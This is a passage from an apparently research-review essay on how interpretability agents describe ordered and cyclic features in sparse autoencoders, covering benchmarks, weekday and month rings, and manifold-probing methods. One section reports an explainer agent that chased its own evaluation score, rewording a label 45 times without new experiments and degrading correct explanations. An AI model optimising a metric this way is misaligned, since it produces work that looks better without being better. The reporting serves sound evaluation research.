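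A contrastive pair is a sweep with two values. For the rising feature, two copies of a sentence, one with 20 and one with 80, would give activations of 0.20 and 0.80, so the agent would know that the value matters. But a steady rise, a jump at 50 and a bump around 80 could all produce similar activations for that pair. A small change to the tool, letting it accept twenty versions of the sentence instead of two, would separate these three possibilities.

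### Functions with known answers

It is hard to tell how well agents recover an order from real features, because nobody knows the right answers in advance. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *FIND* by writing their own functions. Their benchmark has 1,000 functions that take a number and return a number, including straight lines, square roots and sine waves. Some return noisy values or behave randomly over part of their range, and 15% combine two simpler functions.

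The agent can't see the code. It can try any inputs between −128 and 128, as often as it likes, and then has to describe the function in words and write its own version in Python. If f is the true function and g is the agent's version, the answer counts as a success when

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^2\big]} < 0.1$$

GPT-4 succeeded on 33% of the functions, GPT-3.5 on 12%, and the larger Llama 2 model on 1%. The input is already a number, so the agent doesn't have to guess the variable, and the test covers only the later steps of choosing values and recognising the curve.

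#### The misplaced drop

The paper includes GPT-4's full dialogue for one function:

$$f(x) = -4.5\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{5.9}(x-5.7)\right) + 5.2$$

This function stays at about 9.7 for low inputs, drops steeply around an input of 5.7, and then stays at about 0.7. GPT-4 began with −129, −128, 0, 128 and 129. It tried six more values and correctly concluded that the drop lay between −50 and 50. It then requested every whole number in that range. The outputs included 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8.

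GPT-4 nevertheless reported that the function falls between −6 and 0. Its code returns 0.7 at 0, although its first query had returned 9.7 there. It chose its experiments well but misread a list of 101 numbers. Checking its code against the values it had already measured would have exposed the mistake.

GPT-4's code puts the drop in the wrong place but still passes the benchmark's success rule. The code is clearly wrong for only about a dozen of the 257 whole numbers in the range, and its error by the formula above is about 0.04.

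#### Sine waves without the wave

The success rule is also lenient with periodic functions. Take a sine wave with amplitude A that oscillates around the level B. If the agent misses the wave entirely and answers with the constant B, its error over many periods is

$$\frac{A^2/2}{B^2 + A^2/2}$$

A flat line's error is below 0.1 whenever the offset B is more than about 2.1 times the scale A, ignoring signs. Schwettmann and colleagues draw both as whole numbers between −30 and 30. If all these values are equally likely, a flat line would pass on about 22% of the sine waves. A success rate for periodic functions would therefore overstate how often an agent finds a period. Dividing by the variance of f instead of its mean square would fix this, because a constant would then always have an error of at least 1.

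#### Stronger agents

GPT-4 is an old model, so the 33% result is weak evidence of what agents could do today. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), current agents try to rebuild hidden circuits by experimenting on their input and output pins. Claude Opus 5.5 fully succeeded in 21 of 54 trials, GPT-6-Astra in 20, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 7 and GLM-5.3 in none. The two leading agents typically called the probe about 50 times per trial, and each call could cover many inputs. The best agents can therefore plan a long series of experiments and turn the results into an exact description, although this task involved circuits rather than features.

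### Misread activations

More recent agents still make mistakes like GPT-4's when they work with SAE features. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on the reverse of labelling. Each agent received a concept and had to search 131,072 features of a Gemma 2 9B model for the one that best represents it. It could send up to 64 of its own texts per request, enough to try each of the seven weekdays in nine different sentences.

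For the concept "Portuguese", Claude Opus 5 wrote the right comparison, a Portuguese sentence with its Spanish and English translations. It then chose a feature that activated more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). In another task, GLM-5.2 was looking for clinical symptoms and dismissed an activation of 70.25 on a medical history that contained no symptoms.

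The agents sometimes read their results correctly. For "cat", Opus 5 rejected a feature that activated at 44.00 on "Copycat killer" but only 32.92 on sentences about actual cats. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents can design good contrasts but often misinterpret the measurements.

The concepts in this benchmark are categories such as Portuguese, cats and tax filings, so it provides no direct evidence about order. It does give another reason to measure with a program, because an agent that can misjudge which of two numbers is larger shouldn't be relied on to interpret a hundred of them without one.

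### Do the experiments improve the labels?

The published comparisons disagree, partly because they measure different things.

Han and colleagues report the largest gains. Their main measure, generative accuracy, is the share of new texts written from a label that activate the feature at least half as strongly as its strongest top example. At layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, generative accuracy was 0.12 for Neuronpedia's method and 0.67 for SAGE, with GPT-5 writing the labels in both cases. They tested only ten features per layer, but SAGE scored higher in all twelve layers tested.

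Their second measure, a form of simulation score, improved less, from 0.52 to 0.68 at the same layer, and in Qwen3-4b it never gained more than 0.04. Experiments that search for strong activations would likely produce this pattern. For the rising feature, the explanation "numbers from 50 to 100" would have perfect generative accuracy even though it leaves out the slope and half of the range.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used their seven metrics to compare an initial label with up to four refinements of it. A refinement ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. If the initial label and four refinements were equally good, a refinement would rank first 80% of the time, so the results for Gemini and Claude are close to chance. With GPT-4o mini, the initial label ranked first for 37% of features, well above the 20% expected by chance.

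Some refined labels were clearly better than the original ones. One feature was first labeled as expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responds to informal French. However, the win rates don't establish that refinement helps on average.

#### An agent that chases its score

Parkhamchuk and Payne designed their agent around the failures they had found in Delphi's labels. Of the 19 unsatisfactory labels, seven misjudged how broad the feature was, seven described its inputs when its effect on the output mattered more, three were hard to read, and two were wrong. They then scored the agent, Delphi and human interpretability researchers on 27 features of Gemma 2 2B:

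| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The agent could check its own score while it worked, and this shaped its behaviour. For one feature, it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its answer 45 times, seeking a 2% improvement, without running another experiment. It rarely amplified features to see their effects, because what it learned that way didn't raise the score. In several runs, it found a correct explanation and then revised it into a worse one. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

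The human experts had tried to cover edge cases and weak activations, which lowered their scores. One expert wrote that a feature activates in "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and this label scored 59% on detection. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human labels better by their own criteria. They take the low scores as weak evidence that the SAE's features, not the explainers, limit how well any label can score. The scores could also differ because Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote the automatic labels and did the scoring, applies labels in its own style more easily.

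An agent rewarded by detection and fuzzing scores has little incentive to look for order in a feature's activations. For one feature, the label "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing. If that feature were most active in January and faded towards December, discovering this pattern would not increase the agent's reward.

The weekday feature with the 89-word label raises the same issue. Parkhamchuk and Payne's replacement, "temporal information in formal event announcements", is much easier to read, but it also doesn't specify whether the activation depends on the day. Seven announcements that differ only in the weekday would show whether it does. The agent, whose total cost was $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, could have written them, but neither its criteria nor its scores gave it a reason to.

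### Answers that an agent can guess

An agent's explanations can also be checked against published ones instead of being given an automatic score. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, evaluated an agent that explains attention heads and feed-forward layers this way. They used six circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together, in which researchers had already described each component's role. A judging model then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones.

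The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1 and averaged 14 tool calls per component, matched many of the published explanations. But a version without tools, which read a fixed set of results in a single pass, did about as well.

Some of the agreement may also have come from memory. When the researchers asked Claude about one well-known circuit without giving it any results, it listed the component types along with their layer and head numbers. For a different circuit, it guessed an algorithm similar to the published one.

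Guessing is a particular danger with ordered variables. In Greater-Than, one of the six tasks, GPT-2 completes a range of years with a later year. An agent could reasonably guess "promotes later years" from the prompts alone. The published study divided the circuit for this task into only two groups, so a judge choosing at random would match half of the explanations correctly.

To find out whether the agent relied on its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with randomly permuted ones:

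$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{permuted}$$

Accuracy on the well-known circuit changed little at first but dropped substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so the agent was using the evidence at least in part.

To test whether an explainer detects order, an experimenter can shuffle the activations. The same control identifies explainers that guess from a sweep's axis labels. With an agent, the permutation must stay fixed throughout the run, because the agent can repeat a measurement and would detect changing results.

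A text version of the *FIND* functions would be a stronger test. A short program could read a text, pick out a number or count the characters since the last line break, and apply a hidden rule to that value to produce an activation. The experimenter would know the true order, and the agent could not have memorised it. The agent would also have to discover which variable the rule uses, which the numeric functions don't require. As with artificial curves, some of the hidden rules should have no order.

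Haklay and colleagues also object that grading only the final explanation ignores how the agent reached it. The agent's process is easy to check when the explanation claims an order. If an agent reports a steady rise, its transcript should contain measurements at more than two values.

### What an agent needs to test an order

The failures so far suggest four additions to an agent's design.

With a sweep tool, the agent supplies sentences with a slot and a list of values, and the tool returns the mean activation for each value and its spread across the sentences. For variables such as line position, the agent also needs to write a small function that computes the variable from a text. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered giving their agent a full programming notebook but chose fixed tools because they are cheaper and produce readable transcripts. Letting the agent write only this function would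 keep most of these advantages.

A **fitting tool** plots the curve and calculates statistics for trends, bumps and periods. It should also check any rule the agent proposes against all the measurements so far. In GPT-4's dialogue, that check would have flagged the value at 0 immediately.

The wording of a prompt can influence what an agent reports. The prompt in *FIND* told GPT-4 that the function might behave differently within some interval, and GPT-4 described the drop as an interval of unexpected behaviour. A better prompt would list several possible answers: a category, a rise or fall, a peak with a width, a period, and a dependence on the value that follows no order. The last option matters because an agent told only about orders is likely to report them where none exist.

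Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent stops when its best hypothesis no longer changes, its ranking has stopped improving, and new negative examples reveal no further mistakes. The label "numbers" could meet all three conditions for a feature whose activation rises with the size of the number, because texts without numbers would never activate it. A better rule would have the agent predict the activations for new values before measuring them, and stop only if these predictions are accurate and clearly better than those of rival hypotheses. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the agent should report that the order is unresolved.

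The agent should still begin with ordinary activating examples, which help it decide where to run a sweep. In another part of their benchmark, Schwettmann and colleagues built functions that score words according to a hidden concept, such as road transport. GPT-4's success rate was 0.56 when it had to choose its own words and 0.89 when it first saw ten examples, two of them related to the concept. Without examples, it tended to start with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a narrow concept.

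### A run on the period-ten feature

The invented feature with activation max(0, cos(2πn/10)) is a good test because its top examples suggest the wrong answer. Suppose an agent with these four additions has seen 40 snippets containing 10, 20, 30 and so on. It lists several hypotheses, including "round numbers", "larger numbers" and "a repeating pattern".

The agent starts with an ordinary category test, using 12 round numbers and 12 numbers that don't end in 0. All the round numbers give an activation of 1.00. If the agent picked the other 12 at random, about five of them would also activate the feature, which would show that the label "round numbers" is too narrow. If it picked only numbers such as 37, 45 and 63, none would activate the feature, and it might accept the label.

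The agent next has to choose values for the sweep, and a careless choice can hide the period completely. In the dialogue above, GPT-4's second set of inputs was −110, −100, −50, 50, 100 and 110. All of these are multiples of ten, so this feature would return 1.00 every time and seem not to depend on the value at all. Steps of nine are misleading in a different way:

| Number | 0 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 36 | 45 | 54 | 63 | 72 | 81 | 90 |
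|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

This looks like one wide valley between 0 and 90, with a period nine times too long. The sweep tool should therefore use consecutive numbers by default.

The agent puts every number from 0 to 99 into 20 sentences, which makes 2,000 short texts. If the sentence adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging over 20 sentences reduces the uncertainty to about 0.01. That is small enough to distinguish the activation at 10 from the activation at 9 or 11. The fitting tool then compares the hypotheses by the share of the variance between numbers that each one explains. Each hypothesis can use whichever activation levels fit best, and the table leaves out the small effect of noise:

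| Hypothesis | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| All numbers equally | 0% |
| Straight line through the values | 0.1% |
| Round numbers against all others | 35% |
| Numbers ending in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2 against all others | 72% |
| Smooth wave with a period of ten | 86% |
| A separate level for each last digit | 100% |

The original label, "round numbers", explains about a third of the variance. A purely categorical agent could explain up to 72% by listing the right digits. The remaining 28% comes from the gradation among those digits.

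The ten levels in the agent's latest hypothesis could partly be fitting noise, so the agent first writes down predictions for the numbers from 200 to 259, which it has not used before. It expects 0.81 at 251, zero at 254 and 0.31 at 258. A feature that tracks the last digit will match these predictions, but one that only prefers a few familiar numbers below 100 will not.

Before writing the label, the agent needs to check whether the feature responds to the written digit or to the number itself, so it repeats part of the sweep with the numbers spelled out, from "fifty" to "sixty-nine". If the same pattern appears, the label is "numbers, depending on the last digit: strongest for 0, slightly weaker for 9 and 1, weak for 8 and 2, inactive for 3 to 7". If the feature doesn't activate, the agent adds "only when written in digits" to that label.

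## Finding cycles that are spread over several features

An agent with all four additions would still, correctly, describe an SAE's Tuesday feature as "Tuesday". The cycle of the week lies in the relations between the decoder directions of the seven day features, so no experiment on the Tuesday feature alone can reveal it. An explainer needs evidence about all seven features at once.

### Why an SAE cuts a circle into pieces

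Suppose the states of a variable lie on a circle of radius 1. Two decoder directions at right angles span the plane, so the SAE could use them and their opposites to reconstruct every point. But training also penalises the total activation. A point halfway between the two directions needs an activation of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total, while a third feature pointing directly at it would need only 1.00. Additional features around the circle can therefore reduce the penalty, even though they add no new dimension.

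*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a general version of this for points spread evenly over a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere. The proof assumes a penalty on total activation and ideally chosen activations. It doesn't cover SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active, but a tight limit on that number has a similar effect. If only one feature may be active at a time, N evenly spaced features leave an error of up to sin(π/N) times the radius. With 12 features, the error can reach 26% of the radius. Keeping it below 10% takes 32 features, and keeping it below 1% takes 315.

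Engels and colleagues saw this splitting in small SAEs trained on points from a circle. With two features, the SAE had to use both for every point. With ten, the decoder directions spread out around the circle, and only some of the features were active on each point. A circle has no natural starting place, so each feature's exact position is arbitrary. Weekdays are a simpler case, because seven features can reconstruct seven points exactly, and each feature then has an obvious name.

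### From a dictionary to a ring

To find such circles without knowing in advance which variable to look for, Engels and colleagues put the pieces back together in four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and group similar features into clusters.
2. Run the SAE on many tokens and rebuild each state from one cluster alone, ignoring every other feature. Skip tokens on which nothing in the cluster is active.
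3. Project the rebuilt states onto their principal components and plot them two components at a time.
4. Test whether the resulting cloud of points splits into simpler parts.

For a cluster C, the second step computes

$$\hat{x}_C = \sum_{j \in C} f_j\, d_j$$

where f_j is the activation of feature j and d_j is its decoder direction. This removes everything else that the model represents at the same token, such as the topic of the text, which could otherwise hide the ring.

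The clustering method depended on the size of the dictionary. For about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2, the researchers used spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities into a chosen number of groups, in this case 1,000. They found this difficult to run on the 65,536 features from layer 8 of Mistral 7B, so they instead linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours, deleted links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set of features as a cluster. This produced roughly 2,700 clusters.

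Connected sets suit rings because two members can belong to the same set without being similar. Monday and Thursday might have almost unrelated decoder directions, but Tuesday and Wednesday link them. If the threshold is too low, all the features merge into one cluster, and if it is too high, every feature ends up alone. Engels and colleagues found the weekday cluster across a reasonably wide range of thresholds between these extremes.

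In the third step, someone who plots only the first two principal components could miss the ring, because it tends to appear in the second and third. The first component usually reflects how strongly the cluster is active overall, which determines a point's distance from the centre of the ring.

### Testing whether the plane splits

Two unrelated quantities can also fill a plane, so a two-dimensional picture doesn't establish that the features belong together. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes makes it either separable or a mixture. A separable feature has two statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be. In a mixture, some of the points lie in their own lower-dimensional part of the space, as when each breed of dog has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

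Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so the researchers measure how close a feature comes to each. The separability index is

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b})$$

where **a** and **b** are the two parts and the minimum is over all rotations. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one part reveals about the other. It is zero if they are independent, so a low S means that the feature separates easily.

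The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin, straight band:

$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\; P\big(|u| < \epsilon\,u_{\text{rms}}\big), \qquad u = c + \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}$$

Here **v** and c set the direction and position of the band, u measures how far a point lies from the band's centre line, and u_rms is the root mean square of u over all the points. The researchers set ε, which controls the band's width, to 0.1. A ring should have a high S and a low M.

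In the idealised case where half the points lie on one line and half on another, the mixture index is at least 50%, because a band along either line contains all the points on it. An evenly filled circle has a mixture index of about 22%. For seven equally common points on a ring, one for each day of the week, the index is 29%, because a band can contain two of the points but not three. Their separability index is high, at about 1.95 bits, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible days.

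Under the strict definition, those seven exact points would count as a mixture, since a line through any two of them is a lower-dimensional part. The indices therefore can't settle the dispute over whether the points between the days mean anything. They also don't depend on the order of the days, so randomly shuffling the seven days around the ring would leave both indices unchanged. Engels and colleagues established the order separately, by colouring each point by its token and looking at the plot.

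### The rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

In GPT-2, the method found rings for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in order. In Mistral 7B, it found rings for the days and months. The Mistral rings also include some other words in sensible places, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

The researchers ranked 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Under another reasonable way of combining the indices, months fell to 105th. Checking only the top 20 would have missed months in both rankings. The top of the list also contains clusters for "such" and for the letter "B", which have no obvious order, so the indices are better at shortening the list than at identifying cycles.

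The researchers inspected about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters and 2,000 of the Mistral clusters by eye. They found few other interpretable examples and don't know why. Such features may be rare, they may need more than two dimensions, or the clustering may miss them. People may also have failed to recognise some orders in the plots. A language model could help with this, but the study didn't use one to describe the clusters.

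### Do the models use the rings?

Engels and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". These are addition problems in which the count restarts after seven days or twelve months. Combining every starting point with every interval of up to one full cycle gives 49 weekday prompts and 144 month prompts.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
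|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has both rings but performs about as well as random guessing, which would average 7 and 12 correct answers. A ring in a model's states is therefore not evidence that the model can calculate with it.

Mistral's mistakes are more suggestive of a calculation on a ring, though ordinary miscounting could also produce them. Of its 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 are one day early, and 18 of its 19 wrong month answers are one month off. Seven of these one-step errors cross the end of the cycle, giving Sunday instead of Monday or December instead of January.

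The interventions provide much stronger evidence. For each layer, the researchers took the states at the starting day, reduced them to five principal components, and fitted a linear map that sends each day to its place on a circle. They then moved the state to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the state with its average over all prompts. If the model calculates from the circle, its answer should change to the correct one for the new day.

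They ran 294 such interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months, in both Mistral and Llama. In early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the entire state with the one from a prompt about the substituted day. The effect drops around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

These circles came from the arithmetic prompts, so the researchers also tried the plane they had found by clustering SAE features. They subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's score, so a negative number means the new answer scored higher. In layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.58 for the circle fitted directly to the states and −2.01 for the one in the SAE plane. When they applied both layer-8 circles to layer 6, the direct one stopped working (0.03), but the SAE one still gave −2.32. The cluster had apparently captured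 something more stable across layers than the direct fit had.

The researchers also placed the state at many angles and distances from the circle's centre, both inside and outside the circle. The results suggest that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day. No single SAE feature's activation gives that angle all the way around the circle, so a description of the mechanism has to cover the whole cluster.

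In later layers, even the right cluster may not be enough to reveal a cycle. At the last token of the prompt, the answer had no obvious circular pattern in the leading principal components. A clear circle appeared only after the researchers subtracted everything the starting day and the interval could explain separately. An explainer given ordinary plots from that layer would not have seen the circle.

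### Starting from a known variable

Searching a whole dictionary leaves an analyst with thousands of clusters to read. If the analyst already suspects that the model represents a particular variable, such as the day of the year, it is easier to look for that variable's shape directly in the model's states.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, do this by turning each candidate shape into a set of distances. The analyst labels each input with a value y, which for a cycle runs from 0 to 1. If the values lie on a circle, the straight-line distance between two of them should be

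$$d(y_i,y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big), \qquad \delta = |y_i-y_j|$$

If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the distance is 0.87 between neighbours, 1.56 between days two steps apart and 1.95 between days three steps apart. Sunday and Monday are 0.87 apart, like any other neighbours. If the days instead lay evenly spaced on a straight line from Monday to Sunday, those two would be six times as far apart as neighbours.

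The method then looks for a linear projection W of the states, usually into three dimensions, that reproduces these distances as closely as possible. It scores the fit on new inputs by their stress:

$$\text{stress} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i-Wx_j\rVert-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}$$

Lower stress means a better fit. Repeating this for a line, a semicircle, a circle, separate clusters and a few variants shows which shape fits best.

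A circle fitted the dates best in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families when the question was which of three people did something first in the year. When the same context ended with a question about who was born in spring, the states at the end of the prompt formed clusters instead. A label such as "dates, arranged in a circle" can therefore be right for one prompt and wrong for another.

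The stress scores of different shapes were often close, and the researchers needed 500 rounds of resampling to clearly identify the best-fitting shape for each task. They also acknowledge that the method tests proposed shapes and doesn't discover new ones. The analyst supplies the variable and the list of shapes, and the method returns a score for each shape. No language model writes a description, although turning "circle fits best" into a sentence would be easy.

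Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, requires the variable but not the shape. An ordinary linear probe tries to predict the variable z itself from the state x. Modell's probe also learns which function of z is easiest to predict:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(f(z)-w^\top x-b)^2\big]$$

The function f must have a mean of zero and a variance of one, which rules out a constant function, and a penalty keeps it smooth. The probe then finds a second function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It also estimates the direction in which the model represents each function, and together these directions trace out a curve.

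For a simple ring, the first two functions should be a sine and a cosine of the position in the cycle, and should be about equally easy to predict, but Modell did not test a cycle. The demonstrations on Llama 2-7b use the release years of 29,503 songs, films and books, and the locations of 17,381 places in the United States. The most predictable function of time was close to the year itself, and a combination of others could separate the decades. Adding the curve's vector for a target year to the state made the model more likely to complete a prompt with a year near the target, so the curve affects the output.

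If the probe were applied to a yearly cycle using only functions that have the same value at the start and end of the year, the curve would always close. Leaving the ends free would let the analyst test whether they meet. Day of the year would be a better variable for this than weekday, because a smooth curve fitted to only seven values would show little. The method also needs a lot of data, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the largest models. As with supervised scaling, no language model describes the result; Modell interpreted the functions from plots.

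### One group for the whole ring

Dalili and Mahdavi change the SAE to make it less likely to split a ring. Each unit of their dictionary is a group of several decoder directions, six in GPT-2 and eight in Mistral. The SAE keeps only the groups with the strongest overall activation and sets the others to zero. This limit applies to the number of groups, so an active group can use several directions without counting more heavily toward it. A separate penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than necessary.

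The main example is the ring of months in layer 8 of Mistral. In an ordinary SAE, 12 features dominate the ring, but they supply only 28% of the total activation among the 77 features selected for responding to month names, so the structure is much messier than one feature per month. In the new SAE, two groups dominate the ring and supply 67% of the total among the eight selected groups. In the stronger group, the averages for the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order.

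Training this SAE doesn't require a supplied variable, and a language model writes descriptions of its groups. However, the automatic labelling treats each group as a single unit and measures its activity by the length of its combined contribution. If all twelve months lie at about the same distance from the centre of a ring, they produce about the same number. The labelling leaves out the angle, which distinguishes March from September, so even a perfect explainer could only describe the group as "months".

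The group's full coordinates do contain this information. Across ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, colours and countries, a simple classifier identified the member mentioned in the text with 86.2% accuracy using the six coordinates of one GPT-2 group, compared with 68.9% using up to six features from the best ordinary SAE. But the automatic labels scored slightly lower for groups (83.2%) than for ordinary features (86.3% to 88.4%). Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one description may not easily cover several related values.

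Another GPT-2 group, number 1473, responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons. Its five strongest examples all mention a weekday, so an explainer given only these would probably miss the other three categories and any order within them. Dalili and Mahdavi use plots to identify the arrangement inside groups, and they acknowledge that this often depends on manual inspection.

Some of those plots are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers drew group 1473's months as a circle by fitting a projection that moves the months towards their calendar positions. With twelve averages and six coordinates, random data would reproduce 6/11, or about 55%, of the variance in those positions. Repeating the fit with the months in shuffled orders would show how much better the true order fits.

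The steering results don't test the order either. Adding a vector from the Mistral group for months raised the probability of a month as the next word from 5.6% to 78.7%. This confirms that the group represents months, but the measure counts every month equally.

### What to show an explainer

None of these four studies gave a language model the evidence it would need to describe a ring: the labels of the features in a cluster, the similarities between their decoder directions, and the coordinates of the rebuilt states.

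An invented example shows what the similarities add. Suppose that each weekday's decoder direction is an equal mix of a direction shared by all seven days and a direction pointing to that day's place on a ring. For two days that are m steps apart, the cosine similarity is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\frac{2\pi m}{7}$$

which gives the following table:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
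|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mon** | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| **Tue** | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| **Wed** | 0.39 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Thu** | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| **Fri** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| **Sat** | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
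| **Sun** | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Every day is most similar to the days before and after it. The days form a cycle because Monday and Sunday are also similar, with a value of 0.81 in the top right corner. If the model represented the week as a list, that corner would have the lowest value in the table. If it represented the days as a category with no order, all the values off the diagonal would be about the same.

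Linking each feature to its two nearest neighbours, as Engels and colleagues did for Mistral, would connect exactly the seven pairs of consecutive days. In this example, the clustering step already recovers the cycle, but a pipeline that passes on only the list of cluster members discards it.

The table also allows a stronger test than a sweep over one feature. Of the 360 cyclic orders of seven days, only the calendar order places the seven highest similarities between adjacent days, so the p-value is 1/360. That p-value was too weak for a search through a whole dictionary, but here the labels identify one cluster before the test, so the test needs no correction for a long list of candidates.

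Real clusters may have several features for one day or an extra feature for "weekend". It would then be better to average the rebuilt states for each day and compare the averages, which gives one row per day however many features there are.

Unlike decoder directions alone, the coordinates show what the states look like when the features are active. In the example, the shared direction takes up one component and the ring takes up two more. Around the ring, Monday is at 0 degrees, Tuesday at 51, Wednesday at 103 and so on to Sunday at 309, which is 51 degrees from Monday. If the explainer were given the shared component and only one of the other two, the ring could look like a line, with Tuesday on top of Sunday and Wednesday on top of Saturday. It should therefore be given at least three components, or a list of the angles.

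The day names would reveal the expected answer, as a sweep's axis labels do. To prevent this, the experimenter can replace the names with the letters A to G, shuffle the rows and columns, and ask for the order first. A random guess would be right once in 360 attempts. After the explainer has given an order, the experimenter can show it the labels and ask for the description. A short program could also find the best order by trying all 360, so an evaluation should state whether the explainer or a program found it.

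Recovering the order before seeing the labels also means that nobody needs to know the variable in advance. Suppose that a cluster contains one feature for each of the twelve musical keys, and the recovered order begins C, G, D, A, E. An explainer that reads the labels in this order could recognise the circle of fifths, which a sweep through the keys in alphabetical order would not have suggested.

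## Checking whether an order is continuous or a row of separate states

An explainer that has recovered the calendar order of a weekday ring might report that the features "vary smoothly around the week". That could be an overstatement, because seven states can lie around a circle in the right order even if no input produces a state between two of them.

A description of an order can make a weak, a stronger or a very strong claim. The weakest is that the categories lie in order, with Tuesday's state between Monday's and Wednesday's. A stronger claim is that the model also represents intermediate values, such as a state for late Monday partway between those for Monday and Tuesday. The strongest is that the model uses those values, so that moving its state from Monday partway to Tuesday would make it behave as though it were late Monday. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026),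 a study of robot-control models, grades claims similarly, from signals that researchers can extract to signals that steer the model when edited.

A ring by itself does not show that a model represents a continuous order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, point out that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them, and prove that this symmetry shapes the model's geometry. If nearby months also occur together more often, the strongest pattern in a table of these counts is a sine and a cosine with one cycle per year, which place the months around a circle. Counts for the twelve month names are therefore enough to produce the circle, even though they contain no information about points between months, such as the middle of March.

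### The case for a continuous week

Engels and colleagues found nothing between neighbouring days in the rings they built from SAE features. They therefore gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the layer-30 states in the plane of the seven unmodified weekdays. The early version of each day lay towards the previous day and the late version towards the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

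This is the right kind of test because the phrases supply values between the days. But the evidence was a plot without measured angles, and the researchers did not try modifiers unrelated to time.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 states for all questions with the same answer. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, then replaced the model's state with each of 50 successive points along the curve between two days. The output probability moved steadily from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they moved the state along a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

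They also compared distances along this curve with distances along a second curve, fitted to the model's output probabilities. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays. This comparison uses the averages for the seven days, so it shows that the two arrangements match but doesn't show whether the points between the days mean anything. In a summary of the work, Goodfire describes the outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle, with a path fitted through them.

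The smooth change in probability is also weaker evidence than it seems. Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and the state there already contains the answer. Suppose that the remaining layers turn the state into word scores almost linearly. If Monday leads by k at one end of the path and Tuesday leads by k at the other, the probability of Tuesday a fraction t of the way along is

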